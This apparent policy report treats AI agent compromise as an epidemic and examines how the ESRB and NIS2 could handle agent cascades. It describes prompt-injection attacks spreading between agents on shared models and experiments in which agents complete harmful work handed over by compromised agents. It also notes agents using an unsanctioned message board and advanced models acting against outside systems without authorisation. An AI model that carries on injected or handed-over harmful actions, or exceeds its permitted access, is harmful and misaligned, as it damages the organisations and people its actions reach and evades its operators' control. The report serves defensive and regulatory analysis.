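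Finally, p depends on the message's goal. Most goals in the main experiments of *Share-Borne AI Virus* were harmless preferences or false beliefs. When the researchers used only dangerous goals, such as switching off a security control, the share of runs in which the attack reached a fourth assistant fell from 24% to 8% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 76% to 39% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An R measured with harmless messages may therefore overstate how well harmful ones spread.

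### Many agents on one model

The simple model assumes that each transmission succeeds or fails independently, but agents that share an underlying AI model tend to fall for the same attacks. In the extreme case, a success rate of 4.2% would mean that 4.2% of attacks work on every agent and the rest work on none. The average R in the worked example would still be 0.34, but one attack in 24 would reach almost the entire network. An attacker who tried 50 unrelated attacks would have an 88% chance of finding at least one that spreads this widely.

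A low average success rate is therefore much less reassuring when agents share a model. Real networks lie between the two extremes, because agents on the same model still differ in their instructions, tools and memory. Shared models are common in at least one field. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents and found that 12 used models from the GPT-4 family.

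Mixing models helps contain an attack if some of them resist it. If an attack fails on half of the agents, R falls by half. An R of 2.5 falls below 1 once more than 60% of agents resist. In tests by Papadopoulos and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass on instructions that spread among GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 agents.

But buying models from different companies does not guarantee this protection. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* cites a comparison of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had more correlated errors, even across companies. These shared errors suggest that models share weaknesses, though a wrong answer is not the same as a successful attack. An attacker can also design one attack to work on different models. Gu and colleagues made one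 picture that worked on two models, and it infected nearly all of a population split evenly between them.

### An epidemic account of collective loss of control

An outbreak can start without an attacker. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) aims to explain how agents that rarely misbehave alone can misbehave together, as OpenAI's agents did on their unsanctioned message board. In this account, one agent starts misbehaving by accident, others copy it, and some correct themselves or are shut down.

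As before, the reproduction number is d × q, where d is the number of times a misbehaving agent hands work or messages to others before it recovers or someone isolates it, and q is the probability that a recipient adopts the behaviour. When d × q is below 1, the expected size of a cascade is again finite. The rate of accidental errors determines how often outbreaks start but not how far they spread. Even an error with a one-in-a-million chance per decision has a 63% chance of occurring at least once in a million independent decisions.

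The researchers tested how readily an agent continues another agent's harmful work. They built 20 scenarios, including a software release, a refund and a medical data request, and ran each one three ways. In the first, the agent received a legitimate task. In the second, it received a harmful request directly. In the third, it received the record of an earlier agent that was about to carry out the same harmful request, and was told to continue. A modified model with weakened safeguards had written these records. A protected log recorded whether the new agent took the harmful action.

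Four set-ups gave directly comparable results. The agents did harm in 0–5% of normal tasks, 10–90% of direct requests and 40–95% of cases in which they took over harmful work. Three of the four were 30 to 45 percentage points more likely to do harm when taking over than when asked directly. For the fourth, which complied with 90% of direct requests, the difference was 5 points. Testing an agent on direct requests can therefore seriously underestimate how likely it is to do harm when it takes over work from a compromised agent.

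DeepSeek-V4-Flash did harm in 85% of cases when the handover gave it the full record, including the harmful command ready to run. It did no harm when it received a quarter, half or three-quarters of the record, but it never completed a task safely in those cases either, because it always ran out of time or left the task unresolved.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether agents meant to work separately can reach each other. In one widely used testing tool, two agents in separate containers (sealed-off software environments) could exchange data over a shared default network. Another tool blocked the exchange by giving each agent its own network. An operator may underestimate k because some contacts are accidental.

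If the harm rates could be used as q, a misbehaving agent would need between about 1.1 and 2.5 handovers for R to exceed 1. That is a small number, but the experiment covered only one handover and did not show that the recipients would pass the behaviour on. Each scenario ran only once per condition, using constructed records that may differ from real ones. The study supports the claim that other agents' work can easily lead agents to misbehave, but it did not show a cascade, and Wu and colleagues stress that R must be estimated separately for each deployment.

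### Why operators protect too little and cannot measure R

An operator's defences also protect everyone its agents might have infected. If R is 0.8, preventing one compromise prevents five cases on average, four of them further along the chain and possibly in other companies. An operator that counts only its own losses considers a fifth of the benefit and will tend to spend too little on security. The gap is widest when R is just below 1, where a little extra protection prevents the most cases.

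The operator may not suffer a loss itself. Tests by Zhang and colleagues showed that blocking commands can protect an agent's owner without protecting anyone else. Weak incentives may help explain why the researchers found no public configuration with the sandbox turned on, although some users may not know the option exists.

Defences also have drawbacks for the operator. Paul and Nandy's four defences slowed the six-agent system by less than 5%, but the filter wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless content, and someone has to deal with those errors. Making companies liable for infections they pass on could give them more reason to adopt defences, but a victim would have to trace the infection back through agents that belong to other companies.

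A single operator also cannot determine R. Suppose each compromised agent infects, on average, 0.5 others within its own company and 0.8 outside it. Each company would see small internal outbreaks of about two agents that die out by themselves. Every company could correctly report that it had contained its own incident, but R across the whole network would be 1.3 and the attack would be spreading.

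*Share-Borne AI Virus* could calculate R only because it had complete logs from every simulated assistant. No company has complete logs for a real network. A model provider may see suspicious text reaching agents at many companies, but only those that use its model. A messaging platform can see who contacts whom, but not whether the recipient followed the instructions. Operators know what their own agents did next. Estimating R would mean combining these records, which companies have little reason to share unless a public body requires it.

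## The European Systemic Risk Board: from cyber incident to financial crisis

A bank can see its own loans and payments but not the losses that might reach it through other banks, much as a company can see its own hijacked agents but not the wider outbreak. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) has to watch for those wider losses, and in 2017 it set up a group to study whether a cyber incident could cause a financial crisis. The ESRB has since published a model of how that might happen, proposals for preventing it and, in June 2026, a formal warning about AI.

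### What the ESRB protects and what it can do

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the real economy and the EU's internal market. The financial system here covers all financial institutions, markets, products and market infrastructures. A hijacked agent that empties one company's bank account neither disrupts that system nor seriously harms the real economy, but a chain of hijacked agents that stops a country's card payments for a week could do both.

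The definition does not depend on the cause, so an agent cascade could qualify as easily as a property crash. The ESRB has read its mission broadly enough to warn about technology that AI companies develop. A narrower reading is possible, because the regulation describes that mission as preventing risks "that arise from developments within the financial system", and an attack that starts at a software supplier arises outside that system.

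The president of the European Central Bank (ECB) chairs the ESRB. Its General Board includes the governors of the national central banks, the heads of the EU's three financial supervisory authorities and a representative of the European Commission. The board must meet at least four times a year and can hold extra meetings. It needs a two-thirds majority to adopt a recommendation or publish a warning. These arrangements suit risks that build up over months, but the board could hardly direct the response to an attack that spreads in hours.

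The ESRB issues a warning when it identifies a significant systemic risk, and a recommendation when it wants a particular remedy. It can send warnings and recommendations to the EU, member states, financial supervisors or the ECB, and it can recommend changes in EU law to the Commission. It cannot address them directly to a bank, a software company or an AI developer. Whoever receives a recommendation must report what it has done or justify doing nothing, a rule often called "act or explain". The regulation does not impose this duty for warnings, although the ESRB monitors the follow-up to both.

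In an emergency, the ESRB can also send a confidential warning to the Council, where the member states' ministers meet. The Council then considers whether to address a decision to the three supervisory authorities declaring an emergency.

Companies do not report incidents to the ESRB, which gets its information from supervisors, central banks and statistics offices, normally in a form that hides the identity of individual institutions. To see data on a particular bank, it must justify the request and consult the relevant European supervisor. Tracing a cascade requires knowing which organisation infected which, and this process normally removes that detail. An amendment passed in 2025 may eventually help. It requires the ESRB to tell the Commission by November 2027 which legal obstacles prevent it from sharing information with other authorities, and allows it to suggest ways to align the reporting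 rules for financial and non-financial companies.

### Four stages from incident to crisis

The ESRB's 2020 report divides the path from a cyber incident to a financial crisis into four stages: context, shock, amplification and systemic event. *The making of a cyber crash* (Ros, 2020) describes the model in full. One of the ESRB's invented scenarios, an attack on a large "Bank Y", shows how the stages fit together.

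The context is everything that makes the incident possible, including the attackers, the weaknesses they exploit and the defences in place. At Bank Y, attackers use malware and plant people among contractors' technical staff. They spend months in the bank's systems unnoticed, gaining administrator rights and sabotaging the backups.

The shock is the immediate damage. The attackers choose a sensitive date to send large numbers of unauthorised payments, wipe payment data and delete the balances of many accounts. Bank Y suspends its payment systems because it can no longer rely on them. Its foreign subsidiaries use the same central systems, so the incident crosses borders at once.

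In the amplification stage of the ESRB's model, three contagion channels enlarge the first shock. In the operational channel, a failure in one place disrupts work in another. The financial channel passes on losses and cash shortages, for example when a bank cannot repay its lenders or has to sell assets at any price. In the confidence channel, people stop trusting an institution and act accordingly. Trouble in any channel can set off trouble in the others.

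Bank Y's recovery plans fail because the attackers have tampered with them, and by the end of the first day its incoming and outgoing payments are stuck. Other companies do not receive money they were counting on. Customers rush to cash machines, most of which do not work. The central bank could lend Bank Y cash, but only if it believes that Bank Y is solvent and the disruption is temporary. Bank Y may also be unable to pledge collateral for the loan if the attackers have disabled its collateral management system. In a harsher version of the scenario, the attackers announce that they can do the same to other banks.

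A systemic event begins when the financial system can no longer absorb the shock. Bank Y admits that it cannot restore its data soon, several of the institutions it deals with run short of cash, and the country's payment and settlement systems falter. Customers try to move their money elsewhere, but this is difficult because nobody knows how much each customer has.

Ros describes this tipping point with two thresholds. The upper one is the level of disruption at which the financial system fails the real economy, and the lower one is the level within which authorities expect institutions to operate. The gap between them is the system's capacity to absorb shocks. Authorities can widen the gap by reducing the lower threshold, but institutions then have to spend more on resilience.

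The model also leads to a strict test of what counts as systemic. Ros argues that operational problems alone can affect the whole system, but that a systemic event seems to require the financial or confidence channel as well. A cascade could therefore disrupt the back offices of hundreds of banks without being a systemic event, provided that the banks catch up over the weekend and confidence holds. Ros bases this judgement on scenarios and past financial crises. When the ESRB returned to the subject in 2022, no cyber incident had yet threatened financial stability.

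The ESRB worries most about shocks that destroy, encrypt or alter data that record value, such as account balances. Agents with access to finance systems could do this without crashing anything. The hypothetical procurement agent altered such data when it changed contracts and approved payments, and its logs looked normal.

In another ESRB scenario, attackers manipulate the prices and positions that traders see in commodity and futures markets. The errors are irregular, so nobody recognises a cyber attack at first. Authorities mistake the turmoil for an ordinary change in expectations and hesitate to intervene, while falling prices trigger automatic sales that push prices down further. The ESRB thought this unlikely to cause anything like a full financial crisis, but it could put markets out of action for several days.

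### Near misses and the size of contagion

Two ransomware attacks in 2023 came close enough to a crisis for the ESRB to analyse them with its model. In both, criminals from the LockBit group locked a company's systems and demanded payment. The ESRB's account of the attacks in *Advancing macroprudential tools for cyber resilience* (2024) is most useful for what it shows about how contagion stops.

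In January 2023, attackers hit ION Group, a British software company little known outside derivatives trading. More than 40 banks, hedge funds and brokers could not process trades normally. Many recorded trades by hand and sent regulators estimates that they corrected later. ION said little at first, which fed fears of a wider problem. The US Treasury then reassured the market, and some exchanges and clearing houses extended their deadlines.

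In November the attackers disabled a US subsidiary of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, the world's largest bank by assets. They got in through a known flaw in widely used Citrix software because the subsidiary had not installed the available patch. The subsidiary could no longer settle trades in US government debt, a market of about $26 trillion. Bank of New York Mellon took over its clearing obligations, which stopped the problem from spreading further. Other firms were reluctant to reconnect to the subsidiary even after it resolved the incident.

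Both incidents ended because someone unaffected could step in, whether an official with credibility, an exchange that could wait, or a bank with working systems. An agent cascade might remove that safeguard if the substitute ran agents on the same model. The ION case also suggests that a company's size is a poor guide to the damage it can cause, so a supervisor looking for the hubs of an agent network would have to look well beyond large banks.

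*Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (2020), a "pre-mortem" by Thomas Eisenbach, Anna Kovner and Michael Junho Lee of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, estimates how far a cyberattack on one bank would spread through the US payment system if nobody intervened. In the main scenario, the attacked bank can receive payments but not send them, so money piles up there and other banks run short. Such an attack on one of the five most active banks would significantly affect 38% of the network on average. If other banks responded by hoarding cash, the payments that failed to go through could exceed two and a half days' worth of US economic output.

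These figures describe what happens when one bank fails to pay. In the model, the malicious software itself does not spread, but an agent cascade could disable several banks before any payment was missed. The 38% would then understate the damage, though the model cannot be used to estimate by how much.

### Tools for stopping an incident in time

Financial authorities already have ways to handle a crisis. Banks hold extra capital to absorb losses, deposit insurance discourages people from withdrawing their savings in a panic, and central banks can lend to institutions that are short of cash. None of these measures restores a deleted account balance. Most also depend on working computers at banks and authorities. According to the ESRB's *Advancing macroprudential tools for cyber resilience* (2023), authorities can do little if those systems are largely out of action.

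The ESRB's *Mitigating systemic cyber risk* (2022) therefore called for changes to the EU's macroprudential framework, the policies meant to keep the whole financial system stable. The framework had five objectives, such as limiting excessive lending, none of which mentioned cyber risk. The ESRB considered stretching three of them so that, for example, a limit on concentrated exposures would also cover heavy reliance on one technology provider. This would be quick and leave the structure intact. The alternative was to add a sixth objective for cyber risk, which would be clearer but might duplicate the others. Both options concerned the ESRB's policy objectives and tools, not the legal mandate in its founding regulation.

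The ESRB considered coordination failure the most urgent problem, because authorities that act separately can make a crisis worse. One supervisor might reassure the public while another closes a market. Financial authorities also have to work with cyber security agencies they rarely deal with otherwise. In December 2021 the ESRB adopted a recommendation for a pan-European systemic cyber incident coordination framework, or EU-SCICF. The framework gives authorities a channel for sharing information and agreeing on a response before and during a major incident, though each authority still acts under its own powers.

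To coordinate in time, authorities need to know how much disruption is too much. The ESRB proposed "systemic impact tolerance objectives", each of which would set a limit on disruption to one essential service, such as payments, using simple measures such as how long an interruption lasts or how many customers it affects. The Bank of England already has a similar limit, which requires payments to go through by their due date. The ESRB admits that setting these limits will involve a good deal of "educated guesswork", because no cyber incident has yet crossed one.

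Authorities would use lower thresholds to decide when to raise the alarm and when to intervene. The right levels depend on how quickly an incident grows. If the impact doubles every hour, an alarm at half the tolerable level leaves one hour to act, and an alarm at one-eighth leaves three. An agent cascade could be even harder to catch this way, because infected agents may spread the attack for some time before they disrupt any service that the alarm measures.

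The ESRB also promotes scenario tests, in which authorities describe a severe but plausible cyber incident and ask institutions how they would recover from it. These tests assume that attackers have already got in, whereas ordinary security tests check whether they can. A scenario test could include technology suppliers as well as banks, so authorities could use one to examine what happens when a tool shared by AI agents becomes malicious.

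The proposals have reached different stages:

| Tool | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU-SCICF | Share information and coordinate financial authorities in a major incident | Operational, according to the ESRB in June 2026 |
| Scenario tests | Check whether essential services could recover | Exploratory tests by the Bank of England and the Danish supervisor from 2022; on the ESRB's list of existing testing frameworks in June 2026 |
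| Systemic impact tolerance objectives | Define how much disruption the system can bear | A concept in February 2023; not mentioned in the June 2026 warning |
| System-wide backup systems | Keep essential services such as payments running | In a few countries only, with none at EU level, as of April 2024 |

The only working part is therefore the one that helps authorities communicate. Without agreed limits, they may still disagree about whether an incident is serious enough to call a crisis.

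### The warning of June 2026

In spring 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced models that could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and write programs to exploit them. *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board of 25 June 2026* (2026) calls such models a source of systemic risk to the financial system. It refers to them as frontier AI models, meaning advanced general-purpose models that can materially affect cyber attack or defence. The ESRB explains its reasoning more fully in an accompanying note, *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026).

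Much of the ESRB's argument is about the collapse of "defensive time buffers", the time defenders have to fix a flaw before attackers can exploit it. When a researcher finds a serious flaw, the software's maker usually has 90 days to repair it before the details become public. Attackers used to need further days or weeks to turn a known flaw into a working attack, but a frontier model can do this in minutes or hours. It can also examine a newly released patch, work out which flaw the patch repairs and attack everyone who has not yet installed it.

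Banks test patches before installing them, because a faulty one can shut down the systems it is supposed to protect, as CrowdStrike's update did. If models uncover many critical flaws in a short time, a bank must either leave some open or skip tests. Small banks face the hardest choice, because specialists and security tools cost them as much as they cost large banks.

The note's evidence of what the models can do comes from a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. The test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Models released at the end of 2025 completed 34% of it on average, and the newest ones completed every step. This is strong evidence of ability, but the ESRB acknowledges that data on real-world use are limited, so the increase in actual attacks is more certain than its size.

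The second main concern is concentration. Banks rely on a small number of AI developers, cloud companies and security firms, and they often run the same software. A flaw in any of these could expose many institutions at once. The French company Mistral is the only leading AI developer with its headquarters in the EU. The ESRB fears that European banks may lose access to the best defensive tools when they need them, and it cites Anthropic's decision to suspend access to its newest models because of US export controls.

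EU law gives supervisors some view of these dependencies. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which sets cyber security rules for financial companies, requires them to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. The ESRB points out that the registers may miss open-source components and suppliers further down the chain, and that some institutions do not have to keep one. The registers could easily miss an AI agent too. A bank may list the company that sells it an invoice-processing service without knowing which model the service runs on or which outside tools its agents call.

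In the warning, the ESRB asks authorities to take the new risks into account in supervision and stress tests, and banks' boards to commit to reducing them. It also calls for European institutions to have timely access to new models. The recipients of a warning don't have to act on it or explain why they haven't. As a banking supervisor, the ECB has gone further and told the largest banks to assess the threat and prepare a plan of concrete measures by 31 October 2026. The ESRB promised to reassess developments every quarter and to consider other steps if necessary.

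In a letter published on 31 August, Andrew Bailey called the cyber risk from frontier AI the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system. Bailey chairs the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up to monitor financial risks across borders. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reports that he urged companies to prepare for simultaneous disruption at many firms. The letter followed safety tests in which advanced models had taken unauthorised action against outside systems.

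In early December, the ESRB issued a new warning of a "triple shock" to Europe's financial system, linked to cyber attacks and AI, according to iefimerida.gr's *Κίνδυνος τριπλού σοκ για το ευρωπαϊκό χρηματοπιστωτικό σύστημα* (2026). In the same week, Clancy's *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (2026) reported calls for authorities to find "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by large technology companies, which was still a main concern.

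### AI as a weapon, and agents as a blind spot

In both the warning and the note, the ESRB treats AI mainly as a tool that helps people attack or defend computer systems. The note explains, for example, that attackers can link AI agents together to carry out an attack without human intervention. It says much less about attackers taking over a bank's own agents.

In all three of the note's scenarios, outside attackers use AI to break into financial systems. In the mildest, criminals rob small banks and crypto companies. One bank fails, and worried customers move their deposits to larger banks. In the next, foreign intelligence services spy on large banks and central banks for months. In the most severe, a state attacks payment and settlement systems while spreading false information to cause panic, then leaks its AI model so that criminals can join in. None of the scenarios involves a bank's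 own agents following an attacker's instructions or passing them to other banks.

Both texts briefly mention internal agents in a list of places where banks use AI, alongside customer services, business processes and links to other companies. The ESRB says banks find it hard to keep track of all these uses, and adds in the note that poor visibility could amplify risk and hamper suppliers, supervisors and police as they respond. Poor visibility would also matter in a cascade, because a bank that does not know where its agents are cannot disconnect them. But a complete list of agents would not show which of them trust each other's messages, and those links determine how far a compromise can spread.

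The warning's focus on software flaws also limits how much of it applies to hijacked agents. Faster patching does little against prompt injection, which doesn't depend on the kind of flaw that a software maker repairs within 90 days. The ESRB has not yet examined the delay that matters for hijacked agents, which is the time between the first infection and someone noticing it.

According to the note, a bank that suspects an intrusion can investigate carefully, which gives the attackers more time, or respond automatically, which risks interrupting its own services. Banks that rely on agents for routine work would face the same choice. Shutting down all the agents might stop a cascade in minutes, but it would also stop the payments and checks they handle.

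### What carries over to agent networks

The four-stage model can describe an agent cascade with little change. Ros notes that users can leave out the context stage and study only the effects of an incident, whatever caused it. They would not need to know whether hijacked agents or ordinary malware had corrupted Bank Y's accounts. Researchers have also found features in agent networks that resemble those the ESRB says make cyber incidents worse: similar systems in many places, late detection, and attacks that persist after a first clean-up.

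The model needs more detail at its operational stage. Its basic units are financial institutions, so it can show that trouble spread from one bank to another but not that it spread through a shared document, a supplier's agent and a tool that both banks use. It also has no equivalent of the reproduction number. An analyst could use that number to estimate how many institutions an attack would reach, and then use the ESRB's channels to judge whether the damage might become a financial crisis. Nobody yet has the records needed to make that estimate.

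The ESRB's work on common exposures applies almost directly to AI agents, because the ESRB is already concerned about dependence on a few model developers. Supervisors would still have to examine the links between agents separately.

Coordination failure could be more serious with agents than in the cases the ESRB studied. If one large bank disconnects its agents without notice, the companies that deal with it may see only missing replies and failed payments. They may suspect an attack, disconnect their own agents and cause further failures. A shared signal about which agents are safe, and when to reconnect them, would reduce this risk. The EU-SCICF could carry such a signal between financial authorities, but the information would first have to come from model developers and software companies, which are not financial authorities.

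The ESRB's biggest limit is that it exists to protect the financial system. A cascade that corrupted patient records in 50 hospitals, or halted deliveries across a continent, would concern it only if the damage threatened that system. NotPetya was costly but did not meet that standard outside Ukraine. Banks might even absorb the losses from a large agent cascade comfortably. The financial system could therefore work as intended while the people harmed had to rely on other authorities.

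The ESRB needs no new legal power to study agent cascades within finance or to warn about them, and it could do so in its next quarterly review. It lacks the powers needed to trace or stop a cascade.

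## NIS2: security duties, incident reports and cross-border crises

NIS2 lets public authorities receive incident reports directly from companies and give those companies binding orders, neither of which the ESRB can do. It also extends far beyond finance, to hospitals, power grids, water companies and cloud providers.

NIS2 is the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), which replaced a 2016 directive that member states had applied in very different ways. Under Article 1, it aims for a high common level of cybersecurity across the EU. The law can apply to an attack on one hospital, even if the attack does not threaten a whole system.

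Concern about disruption spreading between organisations was still part of the reason for the law. In the recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, the European Parliament and Council of the EU warned that a disruption at one organisation can have "cascading effects" on others (recital 37). They also described attacks that pass from small suppliers to larger customers (recital 56). Recitals help courts interpret a law but impose no duties, so any duty to address this spread has to come from the articles.

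### Sectors and size thresholds

NIS2 applies to an organisation because of its sector, regardless of the technology it uses. Annex I lists 11 sectors of high criticality: energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructures, health, drinking water, waste water, digital infrastructure, ICT service management, public administration and space. Annex II adds seven more, including food, chemicals, some manufacturing, digital platforms and research.

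Article 2(1) leaves out most small companies. To be covered, a company normally needs at least 50 staff, or a turnover and balance sheet that both exceed €10 million. Some businesses, such as telecoms providers, are covered at any size. So is a small company in a listed sector if it is a country's only provider of an essential service, or if a disruption of its service could cause significant systemic risk.

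Article 3 divides these organisations into essential and important entities. Essential entities are mainly large organisations in the Annex I sectors, with at least 250 staff or both a turnover above €50 million and a balance sheet above €43 million. Most others are important entities. Both groups have the same security and reporting duties. Authorities can inspect an essential entity at any time, but they act against an important one only when they have some indication that it has broken the rules.

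Annex I of NIS2 lists banks, but under Article 4 and recital 28 they follow DORA's rules on security and reporting instead. If a cascade moved from a bank to a hospital, the bank would therefore report it under DORA and the hospital under NIS2. Financial supervisors should pass details of major incidents to the NIS2 authorities.

### Agent businesses inside and outside the perimeter

The annexes have no category for AI developers or agent providers, so a company's status depends on how it delivers its product. The table gives the most likely reading of the Directive.

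| Business | Likely position | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital or grid operator that uses agents | Inside, together with its agents | Annex I, Article 21(1) |
| Company that hosts agents or models online for many customers | Inside as a cloud provider, if large enough | Article 6(30), recital 33 |
| Company that installs or runs agents for business clients | Inside as a managed service provider, if large enough | Article 6(39) |
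| Public messaging service that agents use | Inside at any size | Article 2(2)(a), recital 96 |
| Social network for agents | Unclear | Article 6(33) |
| Marketplace for agents' add-ons | Unclear | Article 6(28) |
| Maker of agent software that customers run themselves | Outside | No matching category |
| Developer that only publishes models for download | Outside, unless it counts as a research organisation | Article 6(41) |

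The case for treating hosted agents as cloud services is fairly strong. Article 6(30) defines a cloud service as on-demand, remote access to a flexible pool of shared computing resources. Under recital 33, those resources can be applications as well as servers, and the definition includes software used over the internet. An agent that customers switch on themselves and that runs on the vendor's servers would be hard to distinguish from other online software, though the vendor might object that it sells finished work, such as processed invoices, and not computing resources.

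A company that sets up each client's agent by hand is less clearly a cloud provider, but it would probably still count as a managed service provider under Article 6(39). That category covers companies that help to install, manage, operate or maintain a client's applications or systems, on site or remotely, which is much of what running agents for other companies involves.

The clearest gap in NIS2 is software that customers run themselves. Neither annex covers a company that only publishes such software, however many people use it. Examples are OpenClaw and the kind of accounting software through which NotPetya entered Ukrainian companies. Software makers have duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on product security, but NIS2 affects them only through customers that have to check their suppliers.

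Platforms are harder to classify under NIS2. Article 6(33) defines a social network as a platform on which "end-users" connect and communicate. On a site like Moltbook, agents do the posting, and it isn't obvious whether they or their owners are the end-users. The definition of an online marketplace comes from consumer law and depends on consumers making contracts with sellers, so a library of free add-ons may not qualify. NIS2 applies more clearly to WhatsApp and Telegram, which carry messages between OpenClaw agents, than to the agents themselves.

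The size threshold could also exclude a hub. Suppose a company with 30 staff and modest revenue hosts purchasing agents for 2,000 businesses. It would fall outside NIS2 unless an exception applied. The exception for systemic risk depends on what a disruption of the service could cause, but a hijacked agent service may keep running normally while it infects its customers. Article 2(2)(e) fits better because it covers a small provider that is critical for its sector or for other sectors that depend on it, though an authority would have to know about the company to use it.

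Many agent providers have their headquarters outside the EU. Under Article 26, a foreign cloud or managed service provider that sells into the EU without an establishment there must appoint a representative in one of the member states it serves, and that country supervises it. If the provider has EU offices, the supervisor is normally the country where it makes most of its cybersecurity decisions.

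### Incidents, significant incidents and large-scale incidents

Article 6(6) defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or of services. A changed bank account number in a supplier's record, for example, compromises the integrity of data even if every system stays online. An attack that a company blocks in time is a near miss rather than an incident. A later section examines whether a hijacked agent meets the definition of an incident.

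Companies must report only significant incidents. Under Article 23(3), an incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe operational disruption or financial loss for the company, or considerable damage to other people or organisations. The test of damage to others is more useful for cascades, because a company whose own losses are trivial may still have to report if its agent could seriously harm others.

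The wording is not entirely consistent, however. Article 23(1) describes a significant incident as one with a significant impact on the company's own services, and then refers to the two tests. A company whose services ran normally throughout could argue that it had nothing to report. The argument seems weak, because it would make the test about damage to others almost pointless.

Article 6(7) defines a large-scale cybersecurity incident as one that causes more disruption than a member state can handle or has a significant impact on at least two member states. This threshold is much lower than the ESRB's. NotPetya did not threaten the financial system outside Ukraine, but an attack that seriously affected companies in two EU countries could meet the NIS2 definition within hours.

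All three definitions refer to a single incident, and the Directive has no rule for deciding whether linked events count as one incident or many. If the same injected text passes through 50 companies in ten countries, authorities could treat it as one large-scale incident or as 50 small ones. Treating it as one fits the purpose of the law better. But each company reports only what happened to it, so the question comes up only if someone notices the connection.

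### Security duties and suppliers

Article 21 requires companies to take appropriate and proportionate measures against risks to the systems they use. It lists ten minimum measures, including incident handling, backups, access control and supply-chain security. Under Article 20, a company's management must approve and oversee these measures, and can be held liable if the company breaks the rules.

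The list names no particular technology, so it would apply to agents as part of the systems a company uses. Access control would cover what an agent may read, change or pay for, and asset management would include knowing which agents the company has. The level of security required depends on the state of the art and on cost, so test results could influence the standard. For example, an authority might ask why a company had not used a sandbox, given that one stopped every attack in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

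Article 21(1) also addresses the weak incentives behind many cascades. Companies must try to prevent or minimise the effects of incidents on their customers and "on other services", and must consider how severely incidents could affect society and the economy. In principle, an operator can no longer ignore the infections its agents might cause elsewhere, but an authority would find this part of the duty difficult to enforce because no operator can see how far an infection would travel.

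NIS2's rules on suppliers do not clearly cover every company that an AI agent depends on. Under Article 21, companies must consider the security of their direct suppliers and service providers (paragraph 2(d)), including each one's particular weaknesses (paragraph 3). Recital 85 suggests, but does not require, that they also consider suppliers further up the chain. A hospital that buys a scheduling agent would therefore have to examine the vendor, but it is not clear that it would have to examine the developer of the model the vendor uses or the maker of a tool that the agent calls.

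A customer's agent is not a supplier. Two hospitals whose agents exchange referral letters are not each other's suppliers either, although a poisoned letter could infect the agent on either side. The general duty in Article 21(1) still applies to such links, but a company working through the list of minimum measures could easily overlook them.

Article 22 addresses dependence on shared products by allowing the NIS Cooperation Group to assess the risks of a critical supply chain for the whole EU. The group brings together the member states, the Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. It carried out a similar assessment of 5G mobile networks before NIS2 existed. Recital 91 lists criteria for choosing which supply chains to assess, such as how heavily companies rely on a product, whether they have alternatives and, for emerging products, how important they may become. A widely used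 AI model could meet all of these criteria.

Companies must take the results of these assessments into account when they choose their supply-chain measures. The assessments would help with a common exposure, such as a model that thousands of agents share. They would help less with problems that spread from agent to agent, which can involve companies that share no supplier. The assessments are also optional, and the Commission decides which products they may examine.

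### Reporting within 24 hours, 72 hours and one month

Article 23(4) sets out the reports a company must send after a significant incident. They go to the national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) or, in some countries, to the supervisory authority, which must forward them to the CSIRT.

| Deadline | Report | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours after becoming aware of the incident | Early warning | Whether the cause may be malicious and whether other countries could feel the effects |
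| 72 hours after becoming aware | Incident notification | First assessment of severity and impact, with indicators of compromise if available |
| On request | Intermediate report | Updates |
| One month after the incident notification | Final report | Detailed description, likely cause, countermeasures and any cross-border impact |

If the incident is still ongoing when the final report is due, the company sends a progress report instead and completes the final report within a month of dealing with the incident. The CSIRT should answer an early warning within 24 hours where possible, and must offer advice on countermeasures if the company asks.

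The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of the incident. In many of the experiments described earlier, the infected agents did nothing that would have alerted their owners. A company does not have to report an infection it never notices, and the Directive sets no separate deadline for detection.

The order of the reports could also be a problem, because the indicators of compromise are not due until the 72-hour report. These are the technical traces that let other companies recognise the same attack, and they are what those companies need most. For an agent cascade, they might be the wording of the injected text or the address of a poisoned file. If an attack had reached ten agents when a company discovered it and then doubled every four hours, it would reach 640 agents after 24 hours, when the first report is due, and 2.6 million after 72 hours, provided there were that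 many to infect. The law does require each report "without undue delay", so a company that already has the traces should not wait three days to send them.

Article 23(1) and (2) also require companies to tell the recipients of their services about significant incidents likely to affect those services, and about steps the recipients can take against a significant threat. Suppliers and business partners are not recipients, so if a manufacturer's purchasing agent infected its suppliers' agents, these provisions would not oblige the manufacturer to tell the suppliers.

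Under Article 30, anyone can report voluntarily, including companies outside the directive's scope, and doing so creates no new obligations for the sender. The 30-person agent company could therefore raise the alarm. Article 29 lets companies and their suppliers exchange warnings directly, and one of its stated purposes is to limit threats' ability to spread. It comes closer than any other article to describing how to contain a cascade, but participation is voluntary.

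### From the company to the crisis network

An incident report can pass through four levels, starting with the national CSIRT, which collects reports, analyses threats and helps the companies affected. Under Article 11, the CSIRT also sends out warnings, in near real time if possible, and can send them to organisations outside the scope of NIS2. A CSIRT that received several similar reports could spot a cascade and publish the traces long before any final report was due.

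Article 23(6) requires the CSIRT or another national authority to inform other affected countries and ENISA without undue delay where appropriate, especially if an incident concerns two or more member states. Each country has a single point of contact to pass on such messages. The authorities must protect the company's commercial interests and the confidentiality of its information, which may slow attempts to establish who infected whom.

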